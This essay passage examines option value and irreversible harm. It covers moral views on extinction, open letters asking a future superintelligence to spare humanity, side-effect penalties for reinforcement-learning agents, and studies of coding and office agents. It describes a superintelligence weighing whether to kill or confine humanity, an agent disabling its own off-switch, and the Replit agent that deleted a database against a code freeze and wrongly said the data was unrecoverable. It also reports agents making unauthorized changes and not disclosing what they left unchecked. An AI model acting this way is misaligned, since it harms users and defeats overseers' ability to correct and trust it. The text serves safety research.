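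Moral uncertainty also complicates these calculations because different moral views may have no common scale. A view on which the worst outcomes are extremely bad can decide the result even if people think it is probably false. Forethought gives the extreme case of a view on which there is no limit to how bad the future can be, but there is a limit to how good it can be, which a happy society around a single star would nearly reach. Humanity could reach roughly 10²² star systems. On this view, human survival is bad in expectation if the chance that all of them will be used to produce suffering is greater than about one in 10²².

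Nobody can estimate a probability that small, so a calculation that depends on one is a poor basis for a decision, as in Taleb and colleagues' argument from infinite harm. It is probably better to look for steps that do acceptably on many moral views, much as robust satisficing looks for choices that do acceptably in many possible futures. Preventing a permanent dictatorship is a good candidate, because people who disagree about almost everything else have reasons to prevent one.

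### Doubts about what extinction would lose

The argument changes for people who deny that extinction would forfeit great value. On a person-affecting view, an action is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing. Bostrom calculated that sudden extinction in 2003 would have shortened some six billion lives by an average of about 40 years. On this view, that would be an enormous disaster, but of roughly the same order as world poverty or disease.

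People who hold this view should also be less patient. Almost everyone alive today would die during a 200-year reflection, so they would gain nothing from a better decision afterward. Bostrom argues that someone with a person-affecting view should balance safety against speed, because faster medical progress might let some people now alive live long enough to share in a much better future. For them, a thousand-year delay could lose nearly all of the value at stake, rather than the millionth in his first calculation.

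Others give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. For them, an empty universe is not a tragedy, and a future with many happy lives and some terrible ones may be worse than no future at all. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect space settlement to be bad overall only on views that prioritise preventing suffering quite strongly. Some people with such views may still support human survival if they think another civilisation would cause more suffering.

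One can also value future lives and still doubt that anyone today can save many of them. Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century for ever. It can then expect to survive about four more centuries, and removing this century's risk completely would add only one. If the risk were 1% in every century, humanity could expect to survive 99 more centuries, and removing this century's risk would again add only one. The astronomical figures therefore hold only if the risk falls close to zero at some point and stays there. Ord's plan begins with that step, but nobody knows whether humanity can achieve it.

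Most of these critics still have a strong reason to prevent extinction, because it would kill everyone alive. But they have less reason to accept heavy sacrifices now for the distant future, and those who don't count the loss of potential lives as a harm cannot treat a long delay as almost harmless.

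## Artificial agents that could remove what they do not understand

People can keep humanity's options open only while they make the decisions. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly every kind of thinking, might one day control most of the world's resources. It could then decide whether to remove humanity, as an owner decides whether to remove a structure. It might do so without disliking people, because it had another use for the matter and energy they depend on.

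Some writers argue that a very powerful artificial agent should keep humanity even if it has no current use for people, because it might find one later and could not easily bring them back. Others have tried to build caution about irreversible actions into artificial agents. This caution also matters for much weaker agents, such as programs that can already delete a company's database by mistake.

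### The argument for keeping humanity

Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, addresses a "paperclip maximizer", a standard example of an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He hopes the AI will read his text while it is still learning and improving itself, when it should expect its view of the world to change. The AI could later reverse a decision to spare humanity, but not a decision to kill everyone. Turchin therefore advises it to postpone all irreversible acts at least until it has finished improving itself and has a complete model of the universe.

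Chakrabarti (2025) makes a similar appeal in an open letter to future AIs, revised from a letter other writers published in 2023. He extends the argument from humanity to the whole living Earth. He asks only for a delay, perhaps of hundreds of years, and urges any AI determined to go ahead to first make sure it could restore the planet.

The argument needs four premises:

1. The AI expects to learn something that could change its mind about humans.
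2. It could not cheaply recreate what it would lose.
3. Keeping humans costs it little.
4. Humans do not threaten it.

For the third premise, Turchin estimates that space habitats for all of humanity would weigh about 100 billion tons, less than one part in 100 billion of the easily available matter in the inner solar system. Keeping people would then be worthwhile if there were more than a one in 100,000 chance that they would one day be worth a millionth of the AI's resources.

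The first premise is plausible for an AI that is still learning, but it weakens as the AI learns more. Turchin's advice stops applying once the AI's model of the universe is complete, and an AI that thinks much faster than people might reach that point soon. Even if the rest of the argument is right, it offers humanity only temporary protection.

### A record or a small group instead

The second premise is less secure, because the AI could keep most of the option value without keeping most of the people. A botanist who may want to study a weed later can keep a jar of seeds instead of a whole field of the plant. Turchin's estimates of the resources needed to preserve humanity differ enormously between methods.

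| What the AI keeps | Turchin's estimate of the matter needed | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Information about humans | Several milligrams | Everyone's life |
| A small group in a space base | Several thousand tons or less | Nearly everyone's life |
| All of humanity in space habitats | About 100 billion tons | Life on Earth |
| The Earth as it is | 6 × 10²¹ tons | Nothing |

In the running example, a free record of the structure could change the owner's decision. Waiting is worth 14.1. If the record would provide 80% of what the structure itself would have been worth, removing the structure now would be worth 10 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 60 = 14.8, so she should make the record and remove the structure. She should wait only if the record would provide less than about 68%.

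A defender of the argument can reply that a record of humanity, like the town's record of its pond, would leave out whatever nobody had noticed. This gives the AI a good reason to keep some people alive, but a few thousand might be enough. It would need a much larger population only if it might want to study something that small groups lack, such as cities or world trade.

Turchin accepts that these substitutes exist and even recommends one as a last resort. If an AI must kill humanity, he asks it to do so "in a reversible way", by freezing or scanning people's brains so that it could reconstruct them later. This might preserve nearly all the option value for the AI, but the people could at best hope that it would one day decide to bring them back.

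### Better uses for the same matter

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect a superintelligence to kill everyone, argue in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* that people would not be useful to it. They say happy, healthy and free people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. In chess, for example, a person working with an AI now plays worse than the AI alone. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a superintelligence that wanted a variety of opinions could design many artificial minds that differ from each other more than people do and use less energy.

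They also object that people who hold the opposite view begin with an outcome they like, such as an AI that keeps humans around, and then look for reasons why an AI might want it. Aldo Leopold made the same complaint about bird lovers who invented an economic value for songbirds. Some of Turchin's suggestions are open to this criticism. For example, he proposes that people could sort garbage for the AI, but admits that tiny machines could probably do it more cheaply.

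This does not fully answer the option-value argument, which requires only some chance that humans will turn out to have a use the AI cannot now foresee, even if they are not the best solution to any problem it has today. But Yudkowsky and Soares's point makes that chance smaller, because the AI could probably build a mind with more of whatever skill it finds it needs. A structure adds little option value when it has many good substitutes, as with species in a large forest.

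Humans would be hardest to replace as evidence of how life on Earth really developed, because a designed mind could not provide that evidence. Turchin suggests that, among other uses, it might help the AI predict what kinds of civilization it will meet elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* that an AI would be unlikely to have anything like human curiosity, and that if it did, it could find more interesting ways to use the same matter and energy. Their first point is weaker than their second, because an AI could seek information for its usefulness without being curious. But a record would preserve information about the past better than it would preserve anything else that makes humanity valuable.

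### Whether humans are a danger

When the expected benefit of keeping people is very small, a very small danger can outweigh it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that humans will prove to be worth a millionth of the AI's resources. The expected benefit of keeping them is then one part in 100 million of those resources. If the chance that humans would someday make the AI lose everything were greater than that, and removing them carried no risk, the AI should remove them, even though keeping them in space habitats would take few resources.

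Turchin replies that killing people would be risky too, because an AI that attacked humanity would meet more resistance and be more likely to be shut down. Early on, it would also need people to produce its electricity and repair its machines. By the time it could manage without them, it could probably protect itself from any human weapon, so it would have no need to kill them. He thinks there would be very little or no time when the AI no longer needed people but they could still harm it.

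His reply deals best with direct attacks. But people who can't harm an AI themselves might build another one that can, and that danger could last as long as people have computers and factories. The AI could deal with it by restricting what people do instead of killing them, in which case humanity would survive, but perhaps with little freedom.

### What being kept would mean

People can be preserved without living well. An owner who stores a painting in a dark vault keeps the option of hanging it later, and the painting does not suffer, but a person kept that way would. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI that valued humans as historical relics and conclude that this would also be horrible. Such an AI might preserve human brains or keep a digital file of how people's atoms were arranged. In the most plausible story they know in which humans live on after such an AI, distant aliens buy a copy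 of the record and run digital people for the aliens' own purposes, which Yudkowsky and Soares do not regard as a happy ending.

An AI that wanted to learn from people might have some reason to leave them alone, since interference could spoil what it hoped to observe. But scientists often learn more from experiments than from observation, and the AI might learn more from a few controlled populations than from one free one. We can therefore infer little from option value about how it would treat the people it kept. Turchin and Chakrabarti both ask for decent treatment, but they need other arguments for it.

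### Reasons other than option value

Both letters contain many such arguments, which together can easily be mistaken for support for option value. Turchin uses one formula to add up the benefits of preserving humanity, including other uses for humans, the approval of whoever might be running the AI's world as a simulation, and agreements with beings the AI may never meet. Of these, only the other uses for humans include option value, and only insofar as the AI has yet to discover them.

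According to the simulation argument, the AI cannot be sure its world is real, because its makers may be testing how it treats people before they trust it with any power. This possibility gives it a reason to behave well even if it is certain humans are useless. But it would not know what the testers wanted, and they might conceivably prefer a ruthless AI.

Another argument is that aliens may judge the AI by how it treated its creators, and an AI that spared them would look like a safer partner. This argument works only if the aliens can tell whether the people are alive and well, and faking the evidence might be easier than looking after them. Trade is different because it requires people to have something the AI wants and cannot take.

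These arguments can create option value when the AI expects to learn more. An AI that does not know whether aliens exist, or what they would object to, can spare humanity until it finds out. It is then waiting for information about the aliens, not about humans.

Turchin also suggests that the AI may be wrong about its own goals. Its creators know what they meant it to do, and if it kills them, it may never learn what that was. This would be a strong reason to keep people alive and able to speak freely, but only for an AI that cares what its creators meant. An AI that only wants to make paperclips could learn that its creators had made a mistake and carry on anyway.

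Turchin puts the chance that a message like his would make an unsafe AI safer at about 1%, and calls such messages a last line of defense. That seems a reasonable view of the whole argument. A very capable agent might have its own reasons to put off destroying humanity, but those reasons could stop applying, and preserving a small sample of people might satisfy them. Anyone who wants more protection than this has to influence how the agent is built.

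### Penalties for lost possibilities

Researchers began studying this problem in agents far simpler than a superintelligence. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it a reward. If the designers reward a robot for crossing a room quickly and forget to mention the vase in its way, the robot may break the vase. The designers cannot list everything the robot should leave alone, so they need to give it a general reason to avoid unnecessary damage.

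A ban on irreversible actions would be too strict. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that a robot under such a ban could never make an omelette, because it would have to break eggs. They subtract a penalty from the reward instead:

total reward = *r* − β × *d*

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *d* measures how much the agent has changed its surroundings, and β (beta) sets how much that change matters. A large enough reward can then justify breaking eggs, but saving a few seconds does not justify breaking a vase.

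Their measure of change is called relative reachability. Let *x* be the present situation and *b* the baseline, which is the situation the agent is compared with. *R*(*x*; *y*) measures how easily the agent can get from *x* to some situation *y*, on a scale from 0 to 1. If there are *N* possible situations, then

*d* = (1/*N*) × Σ max{*R*(*b*; *y*) − *R*(*x*; *y*), 0}

where Σ adds up the losses over every *y*. The penalty is the average amount of access that the agent has lost.

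Suppose a robot works in a room four squares wide and four squares long. It can push a box but not pull it. The box is in the second row and second column, and the robot is just to the right of it. The robot's task is to clear the square where the box stands. For simplicity, let *R* be 1 for a situation the robot can ever bring about and 0 for one it cannot.

If the robot pushes the box left, the box ends up against the wall. The robot cannot get behind it to push it away, so it can only slide the box up and down that wall. If the robot instead walks around the box and pushes it down from above, the box stays clear of the walls and can still go anywhere.

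| Where the box ends up | Squares it can still reach | Penalty *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Away from the walls | 16 of 16 | 0 |
| Against the left wall | 4 of 16 | 0.75 |
| In a corner | 1 of 16 | 0.94 |

Clearing the square gives a reward of 1. Pushing the box left is worth 1 − 0.75β. Pushing it down is worth 0.9, because the robot has to walk round first, which takes two extra moves with a penalty of 0.05 each. If β is above about 0.13, the robot will take the longer route, although nobody told it to keep boxes away from walls.

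A simpler penalty would depend only on whether the robot could restore the original situation. It would be 1 whether the box was against the wall or in the corner, so it would give a robot that had already pushed the box against the wall no reason to keep it out of the corner. Krakovna and colleagues make the same point about a robot that would receive the same penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred.

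Using the starting situation as the baseline can also cause trouble, because it gives the agent a reason to prevent changes it did not cause. In one test, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, that can't be undone, so an agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt.

If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to undo its good work. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. They project both cases forward so that the penalty also covers delayed damage.

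### Keeping other goals within reach

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, consider an agent whose designers may have given it the wrong goal. The designers can correct the goal later, but the correction is useless if the agent has already destroyed what the right goal requires. The agent should therefore preserve its ability to pursue the right goal, even though no one yet knows what that goal is.

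Their method gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which it does not pursue but must remain able to pursue. For each auxiliary goal *i*, *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is how well the agent could do at that goal if it took action *a* in situation *s* and then did its best. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The penalty is the total change in these abilities:

penalty = Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|

The agent then maximizes

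task reward − λ × penalty / scale

where the scale is the sum of all the *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅), and λ (lambda) sets how cautious the agent is.

In the room with the box, suppose the auxiliary goals are to get the box into the top right corner and to get it into the bottom right corner. Each is worth 1 if the robot can achieve it, however long that takes. Pushing the box against the left wall makes both impossible, so the penalty is 2. The scale is also 2. With λ at 0.67, the value used in most of the paper's tests, pushing left is worth 1 − 0.67 = 0.33, compared with 0.9 for pushing down, so the robot pushes down. If the owner later wants the box halfway along the right wall, the robot can still move it there, even though that was never one of the auxiliary goals.

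In the paper's own tests, also in small grids, Turner and colleagues chose the auxiliary goals at random. As few as five goals were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner. This supports their idea that very different goals often depend on the same things, much as people in Kreps's theory can value flexibility without knowing how they will use it.

The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that disables its own off-switch gains the ability to pursue almost any goal, and its designers can no longer correct it. The basic version of the method failed to prevent this. It looked only one step ahead, and the shutdown came later than that, so disabling the switch seemed to change very little. An agent has to compare what would happen over several steps to detect the difference.

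When the agent was too cautious, with λ above 1, it never finished its task, because reaching the goal ended the test and left it unable to pursue anything else. Designers therefore have to choose the right amount of caution, which they may not know in advance. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the agent is working, to control how often bad outcomes occur in the long run. This suits mistakes that are acceptable occasionally, but not a deletion that might destroy the only copy of something.

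Both penalties can protect things whose use is unknown, but neither solves the problem of unawareness, because they can't protect things missing from the agent's model, such as the bats in the old railway tunnel.

### Agents that delete data

Most of today's agents use language models to choose actions, such as running a command or sending an email. These agents don't work from a list of every possible situation, so designers cannot simply apply the grid-world formulas to them. They also have access to real data.

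In July 2025, the technology investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, so the agent was not to change anything without permission. It deleted his live database anyway, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. The agent had misjudged both whether it was allowed to delete the database and whether anyone could undo the deletion.

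Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from those used by live applications. He also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. These measures are stronger than telling the agent to observe a code freeze, because they do not depend on the agent following an instruction.

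*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated this incident and others to see whether newer models would repeat them. The researchers ran two commercial coding agents, one using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the other Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no one to approve their actions. In the recreated Replit incident, both agents asked for permission in all three sessions. When the researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in their own software instead of Anthropic's, it caused harm in one of three sessions.

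In nine of the ten destructive incidents tested, neither commercial agent caused harm in any of its 27 sessions. This is encouraging, but an average failure rate of about 10% could still produce 27 clean sessions. In the tenth incident, which involved placeholders (files that stand in for others without holding their contents), both agents caused harm in every session. They lost no files in matched sessions without this trap. Neither agent detected a hazard that passed the user's own check, such as a placeholder with the right checksum (a short code used to confirm that a copy is complete).

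Asking permission might not have prevented that loss, because the user's check would have misled the user too. As with the firm's untested backup disk, trying to use the copies first would have been safer.

### What agents check before they act

Other studies suggest that agents often act before checking what depends on a structure. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) includes a task in which coding agents must delete an irrelevant file. Some agents did not check which other files used it, and deleted the wrong one. In file-management tasks, agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of cases. A reviewer who checked only whether an agent seemed to have finished its task could miss these errors.

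*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures the problem in office work. The researchers gave 11 models 201 tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of the runs, the agent did something nobody had authorized, such as changing the wrong record. The rate was 38.8% when the trap was an ambiguous request and averaged 8.4% for the other kinds of trap. Even among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized change. Many of these changes would be easy to undo, so the figures measure carelessness more than irreversible harm.

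An agent may also see only part of the evidence. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents with tools that returned incomplete lists, such as only the first page of results. An agent that sees only one matching booking may cancel it even though the next page lists another. In 63% of the runs in which one model, Qwen3.5-27B, went ahead, its final message mentioned the other match, but by then the cancellation had gone through.

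Agents were more willing to act on such lists when the action was reversible, which is sensible, but they seldom told the user what they had left unchecked. Of the 12 agents that acted on a first page of results in this part of the study, 11 mentioned the unchecked records in at most half of the runs where they did so. This matters because a reversible action is safe only if somebody finds out in time that it needs reversing. The study also suggests a simple improvement, since telling an agent how many other records depended on the one in question stopped it about as often as showing it the full list.

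### Instructions and barriers

Developers can tell an agent to be careful, train it to be careful, or prevent it from acting. Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave, takes the first two approaches. It asks Claude to be humble about the limits of what it can see and to respect things it has inherited and could not replace, including in the natural world. It also asks Claude to be especially cautious before destructive actions when working on its own, because stopping to ask a person is usually most worthwhile just before such an action.

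The request for respect goes further than option value, because an AI that held this attitude would have a reason to keep humanity even after learning everything it wanted to know, and a record of humanity would not be enough. But writing an attitude down does not guarantee that training will produce it. Even an agent with a good attitude could delete a file because it wrongly believes it has a complete copy.

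Training agents to ask questions is difficult. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that none of the agent versions trained in the study learned to ask which person the user meant when a contact's name was ambiguous. The paper also describes an earlier method that teaches agents to recognize irreversible actions from the order of events. An agent that often sees vases break, but never sees broken vases become whole, can learn that breaking a vase is irreversible. This method works for common kinds of damage but not for kinds the agent has never seen.

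Software outside the model can block dangerous actions, but it first needs some way to identify them. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent believes from what it has changed in the world. Developers can always erase the agent's beliefs by cutting back the text it works from, but they can't unsend an email it has sent. The paper defines irreversible actions much as Fisher and Krutilla do. It also calculates a reversibility ratio for each task before the agent begins, which could help a company decide which tasks need supervision.

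*POLAR* (2026) uses a list of this kind to stop agents from acting. For every tool that can change something, people write down which other actions could reverse its effects. When the agent tries to use the tool, the software looks for an acceptable way to reverse the action and blocks it if there is none. In airline customer-service tests, the average score rose for four of the six agents. A block can prevent a serious mistake, but it can also stop an agent from making an irreversible change that the customer wants.

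The people who write the list also have to know what can be reversed, and *POLAR* acknowledges that they may get it wrong. Deleting a file can be reversed while a working backup exists, but not once somebody has wiped the backup. The command is the same in both cases, so a list that describes only the command doesn't show which deletions can be reversed. The software should therefore test the backup before it allows an important deletion.
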